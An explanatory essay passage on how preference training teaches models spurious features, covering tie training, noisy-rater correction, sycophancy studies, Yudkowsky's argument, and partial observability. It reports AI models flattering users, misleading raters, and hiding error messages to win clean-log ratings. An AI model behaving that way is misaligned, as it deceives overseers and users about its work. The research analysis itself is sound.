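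These gains all depend on what the model already tends to do. A second model that checks the answers adds little protection if it learned to check from the first model's majority answers, since, as *TRUER* notes, it can learn a wrong consensus from them. Rewards from outside the model, such as the verdict of a compiler or proof checker, don't depend on the model's confidence. He and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training with such checks can keep improving a model without the later collapse. Many tasks have no such checker, including most of the writing and advice people use chatbots for. The reuse of model outputs in training also plays a part in one of the ChatGPT cases described later.

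## Why more comparisons of the same kind do not remove the error

A model trained on its own answers gets no outside information about which popular answers are wrong. Preference pairs do bring in outside judgement, but in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML, a machine-learning conference, 2026), Moya, Semendinger and colleagues argue that they can fail to remove a wrong concept however many a developer collects. They proved, for a simplified model, that DPO can give a spurious feature a lasting weight, and that more pairs from the same source only make the model settle on that weight more precisely. The proof excludes some exceptional cases, though these include some quite ordinary ways of rating.

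### Scoring letters by kindness and length

In the earlier example of condolence letters, raters want kindness, and kinder letters also tend to be longer. Moya and colleagues call a feature causal if it makes a response better, so kindness is causal here and length is spurious. The model scores each letter with a weighted sum of its features. It writes each letter with a probability proportional to e raised to that letter's score, which makes the model a log-linear policy.

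DPO starts from a reference model and changes its weights. Let w_c be the change in the weight on kindness and w_s the change in the weight on length. For one preference pair, let Δc and Δs be the kindness and length of the preferred letter minus those of the other. The loss on that pair is

−log σ(β × (w_c × Δc + w_s × Δs)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The whole quantity inside σ is the margin by which the model favours the preferred letter. The loss falls as the margin grows, whether the growth comes from kindness or from length.

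Each pair changes the two weights in proportion to its Δc and Δs, scaled by β × (1 − σ(margin)). All margins start at zero, so this factor starts at β/2 for every pair. If preferred letters are longer on average, the weight on length therefore starts to grow immediately. The factor shrinks as the margins grow.

To find where this process ends, Moya and colleagues replace σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4, which is off by less than 0.02 when z lies between −1 and 1. Writing E[…] for an average over all the pairs that the source could supply, the weights stop changing when

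E[Δc²] × w_c + E[ΔcΔs] × w_s = (2/β) × E[Δc]

E[ΔcΔs] × w_c + E[Δs²] × w_s = (2/β) × E[Δs].

Under the same rule, for any number of features, the second-moment matrix (the table of average squares and products) times the weight changes equals 2/β times the mean feature differences. This equation does not include the number of pairs. The rule also applies to the reward models used in RLHF, because their usual loss is the same formula with β equal to 1 and no reference model.

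### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Suppose that E[Δc²] and E[Δs²] are both 1, that β is 1, and that preferred letters are kinder by 0.5 on average. The cross-moment E[ΔcΔs] is 0.6, because kinder letters tend to be longer. If preferred letters are also longer by 0.4 on average, the equations become

w_c + 0.6 × w_s = 1.0

0.6 × w_c + w_s = 0.8.

The solution is w_c = 0.81 and w_s = 0.31, so length gets more than a third as much weight as kindness.

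Moya and colleagues divide the spurious weight into two parts. The first, mean bias, comes from preferred responses having more of the spurious feature, and it occurs even when the two features are unrelated. The second, correlation leakage, comes from the cross-moment and occurs even when preferred and rejected responses have equal amounts of the spurious feature. The table shows both parts for three values of the average difference in length.

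| Average extra length of preferred letters | Mean bias | Correlation leakage | Weight on length | Weight on kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +1.25 | −0.94 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.94 | 1.56 |

In the last row, the model learns to penalise length even though preferred letters are no shorter than the others. Preferred letters are kinder, and kinder letters are usually longer, so we would expect preferred letters to be longer too. The equations penalise length because preferred letters are not as long as expected.

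Typical margins in these examples are about 1, at the edge of the range where the straight line is a good approximation. Dividing both means by ten would divide both weights by ten, making the margins small without changing the ratio of the weights.

With a limited number of pairs, the learned weight on length in the first row will differ from 0.31. Four times as many pairs will roughly halve the typical difference, but the weight will still centre on 0.31. Moya and colleagues divide a model's shortfall in later use into an estimation term, which shrinks as the data grow, and a shift term, which remains because the best weights for the training pairs are not the best for the new ones.

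On letters like those in training, the model in the first row scores the better letter higher by an average margin of 0.53, with 0.41 coming from kindness and 0.12 from length. If length no longer correlates with quality, the average margin falls to 0.41, and length adds random variation that can make the model choose the worse letter when the scores are close. If the better letters are 0.4 shorter than the worse ones on average, the margin falls to 0.28.

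The learner in the earlier bird example had to choose between two rules, so enough correctly labelled cases where the rules disagreed could make it switch. A model that adds up weighted features can use both rules at once, and the mixture that best fits the training pairs may include the spurious rule.

### Where the spurious weight is zero

In the middle row of the table, mean bias and leakage cancel exactly. To find when this happens, set w_s to zero in both equations. The first then gives w_c = (2/β) × E[Δc] / E[Δc²], and the second holds only if

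E[Δs] = E[ΔcΔs] × E[Δc] / E[Δc²].

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.3. This is the extra length expected in preferred letters simply because they are kinder. The spurious weight is proportional to the actual extra length minus this expected amount, so it is positive when the actual extra length is 0.4 and negative when it is 0.

According to the theorem, a spurious feature with a non-zero mean or a non-zero cross-moment "generically" has a non-zero weight. Moya and colleagues define "generically" in a footnote to the proof as outside a set of cases with measure zero. Someone who picked the means and moments at random from a continuous range would therefore have zero probability of getting exactly 0.3. But the means and moments of real preference data depend on how people rate, and some ways of rating produce exactly 0.3.

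One of them is the standard model of choice, known as the Bradley–Terry model, when raters apply it to kindness alone. Let d_c and d_s be the differences in kindness and length between letter A and letter B, with the names A and B assigned at random. A rater chooses A with probability σ(k × d_c), where k measures how sensitive the rater is to kindness. If k × d_c is small, the probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B is about k × d_c / 2. Averaging over pairs gives

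E[Δc] = (k/2) × E[d_c²] and E[Δs] = (k/2) × E[d_c × d_s].

Squares and products stay the same whichever letter wins, so E[d_c²] equals E[Δc²] and E[d_c × d_s] equals E[ΔcΔs]. Dividing one mean by the other gives the zero condition, so length gets no weight. With the original loss instead of the straight-line approximation, this holds even if the margins are not small. DPO then fits the same formula that produced the choices, so with unlimited data it recovers the raters' weights, including the zero for length.

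The zero condition also holds if raters choose by kindness in some other way, such as always taking the kinder letter, provided that d_c and d_s are jointly Gaussian. In that case, among pairs with a given difference in kindness, the average difference in length is the kindness difference times E[d_c × d_s] / E[d_c²]. Since raters choose only by kindness, they don't favour longer or shorter letters among these pairs. The average extra length of preferred letters is therefore their average extra kindness times the same ratio, which is the zero condition again.

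In both cases, preferred letters are longer on average and length is correlated with kindness. Both of the theorem's conditions are therefore met, yet the weight on length ends at zero.

### What the result depends on

A spurious weight lasts only if something breaks this cancellation. A likely cause is that the model's causal features measure quality imperfectly. Suppose that raters respond to a hidden quality, and that differences in quality have a correlation of 0.87 with differences in the model's measure of kindness and 0.69 with differences in length. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the cross-moment is 0.87 × 0.69 = 0.6. If preferred letters are kinder by 0.5 on this measure, they are longer by 0.4, as in the first row of the table. Length gets a weight of 0.31 because it contains information about quality that the measure of kindness lacks, so using it improves predictions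 of these raters' choices.

Raters may also favour length themselves, which is a form of systematic noise. Or the relation between length and kindness may be curved, so that no straight line gives the average length for each level of kindness.

Stopping training early or penalizing large weights can have a similar effect. In the middle row of the table, if training moves the weights smoothly from zero, the weight on length rises to 0.24 before falling back to zero. When the weight on length peaks, the weight on kindness has reached only 0.61. A developer who stopped training then would have a model that relied on length, although further training on the same pairs would correct it. A penalty on large weights makes some of that reliance permanent. For example, a penalty equivalent to adding 0.4 to both E[Δc²] and E[Δs²] leaves a weight of 0.15 on length.

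Moya and colleagues treat the zero case as an exact cancellation that wouldn't occur in a typical problem. They also say their theory doesn't require Bradley–Terry raters, because it depends only on the statistics of the feature differences. The equations do depend only on those statistics, but the raters' behaviour largely determines them. The paper also assumes that changing only the spurious features never changes what people prefer. Under that assumption, Bradley–Terry raters would produce no lasting spurious weight unless something else broke the cancellation.

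Their own linear simulations are consistent with this reading. The researchers ran 15,000 training steps on three kinds of data:

- When they set the means and moments directly, without simulating any raters, the spurious weights approached the predicted non-zero values.
- When simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model on causal features alone, the spurious weights rose and then drifted downwards. They were still above the predicted values at the end, by which time the margins had grown too large for the straight-line approximation.
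- When simulated raters also valued the spurious features, the model learned a spurious weight. Its final size matched the prediction after a correction for large margins.

The derivation in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* supports the claim that more pairs won't help if the source's statistics give the spurious feature a weight, but will help if the weight comes from too little data or too little training. The paper's lay summary on the conference website contains the broader claim that more data won't fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes.

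### A plateau at 25%

The strongest experimental evidence for a lasting error comes from a small neural network. Moya and colleagues gave each simulated item a hidden quality, and simulated raters compared items by that quality alone. The causal features tracked the quality noisily. The spurious features also tracked it in training, and one did so with much less noise (a listed level of 0.15, against 1.0 for the causal features). A fixed random network then scrambled all the features together so that the model could not read any of them directly.

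When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations in the test data, accuracy was about 25%, half of what guessing would give. It stayed near that level as they increased the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This is good evidence of a lasting error, but the setup favoured one. As with the imperfect measure of kindness, the spurious features held information about quality that the causal ones lacked, so even an ideal predictor trained on these pairs would have relied on the spurious features.

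A linear simulation with up to 50,000 pairs also levelled off, just below chance. This result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the data in two different ways. In the settings listed for this simulation, labels depend only on the causal features, so the spurious weight should shrink as the data grow. But in the paper's general description of its linear data, choices depend on both causal and spurious features, which would fit the plateau better.

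Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels. A formula calculated each hotel's quality from its price, distance from the user's destination, star rating and amenities, and the label always marked the better hotel as the correct choice. Seven other details had no effect on quality: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, the better hotel almost always looked more attractive on these details too, with a newer building or a larger lobby, for example. After one pass through 5,000 pairs, the model chose the better hotel in 92% of test pairs when this correlation was kept, 74% when it was removed and 64% when it was reversed.

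The fall from 92% to 64% shows that the model relied on the irrelevant details. It also used the relevant ones, since it still did better than chance when the two conflicted. The irrelevant details were probably easy to use because each one reflected a hotel's overall quality, which the model otherwise had to work out by combining price, distance and stars. The researchers used only one training size and a single pass, so the experiment can't show whether more pairs would have removed the error.

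### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data, although ties would ordinarily seem useless for learning preferences. A tie is a pair of responses that are equal in quality but differ in other features, such as two equally kind letters, one much longer than the other. In tie training, the developer tosses a coin to decide which response to mark as better, then adds the pair to the ordinary data without changing the loss function.

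Random labels on tied pairs systematically weaken a preference the model already has. Suppose the model scores the longer letter higher by a margin of 1. If the coin flip marks the longer letter as better, the pair pushes the weight on length up with a strength of 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. If it marks the shorter one as better, the pair pushes the weight down with a strength of 1 − σ(−1) = 0.73. On average, the push is downwards with a strength of 0.23. This average push disappears when the model scores both letters equally, so training on ties moves the weight towards zero but does not tend to push it past zero. If the developer always marked the shorter letter as better, the model could learn to score longer letters lower.

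Ties don't push the weight on kindness, because the two letters are equally kind and Δc is zero. In the equations, ties add nothing to the means and increase only the average square of the spurious difference, E[Δs²]. If a fraction α of the pairs are ordinary and the average squared difference in length among ties is T, this term increases by T × (1 − α) / α.

The table applies this to the example in which length began with a weight of 0.31. In the middle column, tied letters differ in length about as much as ordinary pairs do (T = 1). In the last column, the developer uses tied letters that differ more in length (T = 5).

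| Ties as a share of all pairs | Weights on length and kindness, T = 1 | Weights on length and kindness, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 and 0.81 | 0.31 and 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.27 and 0.84 | 0.17 and 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.21 and 0.88 | 0.09 and 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.12 and 0.93 | 0.04 and 0.98 |

As the weight on length falls, the weight on kindness rises to compensate, approaching 1.00, the value it would have if the model couldn't detect length at all. Ties of this kind can only shrink the weight on a spurious feature when there is just one, but when there are several, some sets of ties could in principle make matters worse. The general theorem includes an extra condition that rules this out.

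In the neural-network experiment, replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%, but only once the training set was fairly large. For the hotel model, the researchers compared two kinds of tie, each making up 30% of the training pairs. In informative ties, one of two nearly equal hotels had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In uninformative ties, the details still followed quality, so the two hotels had similar details.

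| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the ten-point gap between them in the last column must come from what the ties contained. The model with informative ties still did better with the correlation kept than with it removed, which suggests that the irrelevant details still had some effect on it. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 64% to about 75%, and making them half the data raised it to 86%.

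### Which ties help most

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) studied how to get the same benefit from fewer ties. Training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two letters equally, so the researchers derived two ways to pick more useful ties, both starting from a model trained only on ordinary pairs.

The more exact method estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would change the model's overall reliance on spurious features. It accounts for how the other weights would readjust, and it sometimes predicts that a tie would increase the reliance. When the researchers added single ties in linear simulations and retrained the model each time, the predicted direction of change was right for 99.8% of ties. But the calculation takes a lot of compute for a large network.

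The method that needs less computation picks the ties on which the model has the largest margin m, in either direction. If the spurious differences among ties follow a certain Gaussian distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 3.3 times as much as one with a margin of 1. A developer can calculate the margins just by running the model on each response.

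The researchers tested both methods on a new version of the hotel task and on pairs of safe and unsafe answers with blue diamond emojis added. The safe answer was always preferred, and in training it usually had more diamonds. They made ties by giving a hotel another hotel's irrelevant details or by deleting the diamonds from a safe answer. Without ties, the hotel model scored 30.5% when the correlation was reversed and 73.4% when it was removed. The next table shows the results after adding 500 ties from a pool of 2,000.

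| Task and test | 500 ties picked at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% |

The method that needs less computation did about as well as the exact one on hotels and better on emojis. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, also improved with selected ties, but that result comes from a single run.

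They tested with the correlation removed rather than reversed because accuracy under reversed correlations can rise for the wrong reason. A model that had learned to prefer hotels with old buildings and small lobbies would do well if the better hotels had those details. When the details have no relation to quality, a preference in either direction only causes errors.

Higher accuracy on both tests doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the spurious feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues also measured how strongly the hotel model separated equally good hotels, using the average squared margin on ties kept out of training. This average was 27.4 for the model trained without ties and 0.5 for a new model trained from the start with all 2,000 ties. When they instead continued training the model that already had the error, its accuracy with the correlation removed rose from 73.4% to 86.9%,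 but its average squared margin rose to 32.8. Further training may have enlarged all of the model's margins. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer with plenty of ties would do better to retrain from the original model than to repair the faulty one. With only 100 ties, continued training gave the higher accuracy.

Giving up a spurious feature can also reduce accuracy. In the linear simulations, where simulated raters again judged a hidden quality, adding the full pool of ties lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 86.0% to 84.2%. On the emoji task, it fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss was to be expected, because the spurious features had helped predict the right answer under those conditions.

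### Someone has to recognise a tie

Tie training depends on judging when two responses are equally good, and developers may lack a reliable way to do this. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that exact equality is hard to verify, because people can only estimate quality from noisy feedback or imperfect reward models. They argue that the responses need only differ much less in quality than in spurious features. In a simulation where tied responses differed slightly in their causal features, training on ties still removed most of the weight on spurious features.

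The errors in that simulation were independent of the spurious features, so it covers raters who are imprecise but not raters who favor longer letters. Suppose a rater treats each unit of extra length as worth 0.2 units of kindness. This rater will call two letters equal when the longer one is slightly less kind. Using such ties as feedback trains the model to score those letters equally. To do that, it must give length 0.2 times the weight it gives kindness, so it learns the rater's bias.

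Biased ties may still help if their bias is smaller than the one the model has already learned. With 25% ties and T = 1, they reduce the weight on length from 0.31 to 0.26, while true ties reduce it to 0.21. But when ordinary pairs gave length no weight, the same biased ties would create a weight of 0.07.

Developers can make ties themselves instead of relying on a rater's judgment. If they know the spurious feature, they can edit a response to change only that feature, as with the emojis. If they only suspect several features, Moya and colleagues suggest rewriting responses to vary each of them while preserving the content. Developers don't need to name every feature, because ties reduce the weight on any feature that differs between the tied responses. Someone still has to check that the rewriting left the quality unchanged.

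A 2025 method called RRM takes another approach and pairs two responses written for other prompts. For a question about tax, these might be a letter of condolence and a soup recipe, which are about equally useless as answers. Building such pairs doesn't require knowing the spurious feature, but Moya, Matlia and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover them, because the two responses generally differ in content as well as in style.

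None of these experiments tested whether people can recognise ties among ordinary responses. In the hotel tasks a formula determined the quality of every hotel, and in the emoji task the researchers made each tie by deleting symbols from a single answer.

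## When the human feedback itself is wrong

Whether raters' mistakes are systematic usually affects learning more than how many there are. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, while systematic ones, such as rating longer letters as slightly kinder, lead the learner to a different concept.

### The rule that best predicts the ratings

Suppose raters mark 1,000 answers to factual questions as good or bad, and 100 of the answers are wrong but confidently worded. The intended concept is that an answer is good if it is correct. A learner might instead adopt the wrong concept that an answer is good if it is correct or confidently worded. The two concepts differ only on the 100 confident wrong answers.

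| The raters' 70 mistakes | Labels that fit "correct" | Labels that fit "correct or confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random over all 1,000 answers | 930 | about 844 |
| All of them approvals of confident wrong answers | 930 | 970 |

The raters are equally accurate in both rows. When their mistakes are random, the intended concept fits the labels best, and no other rule based on the answers' features could be expected to predict new labels better. When their mistakes all favour confidence, the wrong concept fits 40 more labels than the intended one. With 10,000 answers of the same kind, it would fit 400 more. A learner trying to predict the labels should then adopt the wrong concept, because it predicts them better.

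Even when errors are random, a learner needs more labels to reach the same precision, roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many if a share e of them is wrong. That is 1.35 times as many at an error rate of 7%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. Neural networks can tolerate a great deal of this noise. They can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the right label stays slightly more common than any particular wrong one.

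### Raters who share their mistakes

Random errors make raters disagree with each other, but systematic errors may not, since everyone can make the same mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives figures that help separate the two. Ten students with programming experience judged whether AI-written programs were correct, with up to ten minutes for each. The correlation between different people's verdicts was 0.63. If raters approve about half the programs, two raters will disagree on nearly one program in five.

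The correlation between a student's verdict and the program's correctness was only 0.49. If correctness were the only thing linking two students' verdicts, those verdicts would correlate at 0.49², or about 0.24. They correlated at 0.63, so the students probably shared many of their mistakes. This limits how much a developer can gain by hiring more raters and averaging their verdicts.

| Raters per program | Correlation of the average verdict with correctness | The same, if raters' errors were independent |
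|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The calculation assumes that both correlations describe comparable programs and that the raters are similar. Because there were only ten students and one kind of task, the gap between the columns matters more than the exact figures.

Wen and colleagues also identified a likely source of the shared mistakes. In a pilot study, their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs. The researchers imitated this with a rule that approved any program passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts and predicted them better than actual correctness did. The disagreement cases are programs that pass the easy tests but fail a harder one.

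### Yudkowsky's argument

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons why he thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their answers therefore includes the errors, so a system that learns perfectly from human feedback learns an unfaithful version of what people want. He concludes that a powerful system that maximizes the ratings will kill the raters.

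The Bayesian learner described earlier needs fairly few ratings to favour a rule that includes an error if the error is short to describe. Adding "or confident", for example, lengthens the rule by only a few bits. The programming verdicts support this part of the argument, since "passes two easy tests" is a short rule and predicted the verdicts better than correctness did.

Wrong ratings alone are not enough to show that catastrophe would follow. Yudkowsky adds in item 18 that a system can get high ratings by deceiving or replacing its raters as well as by doing good work. In item 21 he argues that training can correct a false belief about the world because the belief leads to failed predictions, but a goal that fits the ratings on the training cases produces no such failures, no matter how bad its results are elsewhere.

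In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a sceptic asks why a slight, predictable bias in a reward model should be catastrophic. The other participant answers that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, but that human ratings are sometimes very far from what people want. For example, a visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues, yet queues may make up only about 30% of their memory of it. A strong optimizer would exploit the worst of these gaps. Even if it had a good concept of human happiness, it might still pursue high ratings, because training rewards high ratings wherever the two differ.

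The sceptic suggests that enough varied examples might specify every aspect of happiness that people care about. As with the raters who followed the background, this works only if people correctly label most of the cases where the spurious pattern and the intended concept give different answers.

The sceptic also suggests that simple rules such as "don't hurt people" are easier to learn than a detailed model of the rating process, and might persist once learned. Simplicity bias makes this more likely, but with enough data the networks trained on watermarked digits switched to a feature that was harder to learn and predicted the labels better. A detailed model of the raters could be such a feature.

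As noted in the dialogue, item 20 describes what would happen if a system maximized its ratings, but not whether training produces such a system. Experiments on current models can't test the claim about extinction. They support Yudkowsky's account of what a learner acquires from biased ratings much better than they support his forecast.

### Noise that varies between responses

Raters can be right on average and still teach a model the wrong thing about some responses. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for ratings of single responses, such as likes. In one example, a reply that moves a meeting to the wrong time is clearly worse than one that moves it to the right time, so raters should mostly agree. Ratings will vary much more when one reply offers practical help and another offers sympathy.

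Let ρ be the chance that the rating of a particular response is wrong. The average loss on that response is then

(1 − ρ) × (loss on the right label) + ρ × (loss on the wrong label).

When raters mislabel more than half of one kind of answer, the wrong label has the larger weight in training. Suppose four in five good answers are worded plainly and the rest hesitantly, and raters wrongly reject 10% of the plain ones and 60% of the hesitant ones. Overall, they wrongly reject 20% of good answers. A model that starts by giving every answer a 50% chance of approval gets an average push of 0.4 upwards on the plain answers and 0.1 downwards on the hesitant ones. It settles at 90% for plain answers and 40% for hesitant ones, so it scores good hesitant answers as bad.

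A developer who knows the error rates can undo this. Let μ be the chance that raters reject a response that is good, and ν the chance that they approve one that is bad. The estimated true label is

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν),

where r is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. For hesitant answers, take μ = 0.6 and ν = 0.1. Raters approve 40% of the good ones, and the formula turns this into (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 1. They approve 10% of the bad ones, which becomes 0. Both results are right, although raters reject most of the good answers. Assuming one error rate of 20% for every answer would fail here, because it turns the 40% into (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.33.

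CleanRM builds the same correction into the loss. With these rates, an approval contributes three times the loss on "good" minus twice the loss on "bad". Pan and colleagues proved that this kind of corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the right labels, as long as the error rates are accurate and μ + ν is below 1. Keeping μ + ν below 1 means that, among similar responses, raters must approve good ones more often than bad ones. The guarantee would not apply if raters approved confident nonsense more often than confident, correct answers.

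Developers generally can't work out the error rates from noisy ratings alone, so CleanRM also uses a few labels known to be right. A small network outputs values of μ and ν for each response. The formula uses these to convert the noisy ratings into estimated labels, and training adjusts the network until the responses and their estimated labels together resemble the clean set. CleanRM measures this resemblance with optimal transport, which calculates the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another.

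Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest at rates that varied between responses. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that a reward model accounts for. A negative value means the model predicts those labels less accurately than always guessing their average would.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Corrected with one error rate for all responses | Best competing method | CleanRM |
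|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

Most of the recovery doesn't depend on CleanRM, since the best competing method, which also uses clean labels, came close. A language model trained against the better reward model also behaved more safely, scoring 0.794 on one safety test, compared with 0.665 when the reward model had learned directly from the noisy ratings.

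The "clean" labels in these experiments were the datasets' original ratings, and the researchers used a model to generate the noisy ones. The results show that a few trusted labels can help undo added errors, but they don't show that the method removes errors already in the original ratings. To correct a bias that all raters share, a developer would need clean labels from someone who doesn't share it.

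### Do raters prefer agreement?

Reward models can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues of a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. In that study, a language model trained against the reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence from 2023 that people approve flawed answers that are long, assertive or flattering.

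Recent work has focused on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. A common explanation is that raters like agreement and so teach models to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score how much each response agreed with it. In validation, the model's verdicts matched human verdicts on about 92% of examples.

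| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | More often chosen when responses differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | More agreeable, 59% of the time |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | More agreeable, 59% of the time |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | More agreeable, 52% of the time |

A developer would want some of this preference for agreement, because users are often right. When a user made a valid factual claim, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by over 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Invalid claims about morals or relationships are a better test of whether the feedback is wrong. For those claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment people chose the less agreeable response more often, by 2.3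 points.

The datasets also differed in who rated the replies. Chatbot Arena collected votes from people comparing replies to their own prompts, HH-RLHF asked paid workers to imagine that they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The margin was larger when the stakes for the user were high than when they were low in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8 points), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

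These results weaken the claim that human feedback teaches flattery because raters generally prefer it. But accurate ratings could still teach a model to agree too much. If most users in a dataset are right, good answers usually agree with them, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to associate agreement with reward in general. Agreement would then be a spurious feature, and the disagreement cases would be conversations in which the user is wrong.

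An AI judge can introduce the error too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with judges told to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play down those qualities. The researchers chose qualities likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

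### Sycophancy from neutral comparisons

A model can also learn to give in to users from comparisons that don't favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. The test used 1,000 questions and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to flat demands for a correction. OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

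Nearly half of OLMo's preference pairs involved no rater. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response in these pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone made OLMo give in more often, 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

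They then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

The preference pairs look harmless. Only 4% contain more than one exchange. A search found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of those was an example of the unwanted behaviour. Preferred and rejected responses agreed with users about equally. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. A general lesson that agreement is good therefore can't easily explain the result.

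Blank and colleagues base their explanation on what DPO tries to fit. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the best way to predict the labels is to judge which model probably wrote each response. The developer intends the pairs to teach quality, but the labels also fit every other difference between the two models. It is still unclear exactly how a model picks up the habit of giving in from text that doesn't show it.

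The error doesn't seem to depend on a few bad examples. Removing the 60,000 comparison pairs that looked most responsible had little effect, even though the method used to pick them works for another unwanted behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reproduce the full increase in how often the model gave in, and the increase grew with the number of pairs.

Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses had at least as strong an effect as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase. Drawing the responses from many models also reduced the effect, so it may be a practical precaution. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured only one form of sycophancy, so it's uncertain how much this mechanism contributes to sycophancy in large commercial systems.

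### Raters who see only part of what happened

Careful, unbiased raters can still reward the wrong behaviour if they don't see all of it. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this problem, known as partial observability, in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

Suppose an AI agent repairs software and the rater sees only a log. The log is clean if the agent fixed the fault, but also if it hid the error message. The rater believes that 90% of clean logs come from real repairs, so they value a clean log at 0.9 times the value of a repair plus 0.1 times the value of a cover-up. In their feedback, they rate a clean log 8 points higher than a log with errors. Two quite different reward functions fit this feedback.

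| What the agent did | What the rater sees | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the fault | Clean log | 10 | 8 |
| Hid the error message | Clean log | −10 | 8 |
| Failed openly | Log with errors | 0 | 0 |

A clean log is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points under A and also 8 under B, so more feedback on the same two kinds of log cannot distinguish A from B. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it gives every clean log the same score and arrives at B. If A is what the rater really values, B scores the worse agent higher. An agent that fixes 60% of faults and fails openly on the rest averages 4.8 points under B, while one that always hides the message gets 8. Under A, the first agent is worth 6 points and the second −10.

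Lang and colleagues compared the behaviour that earns the best ratings with the behaviour that is really best. They proved that if neither is best by both standards, raters must overestimate the top-rated behaviour more than the other, underestimate it less, or both. Hiding an error message, for example, increases overestimation. Reducing underestimation can be harmless, but it becomes wasteful when an agent spends effort on being seen, like a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in. The result holds even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

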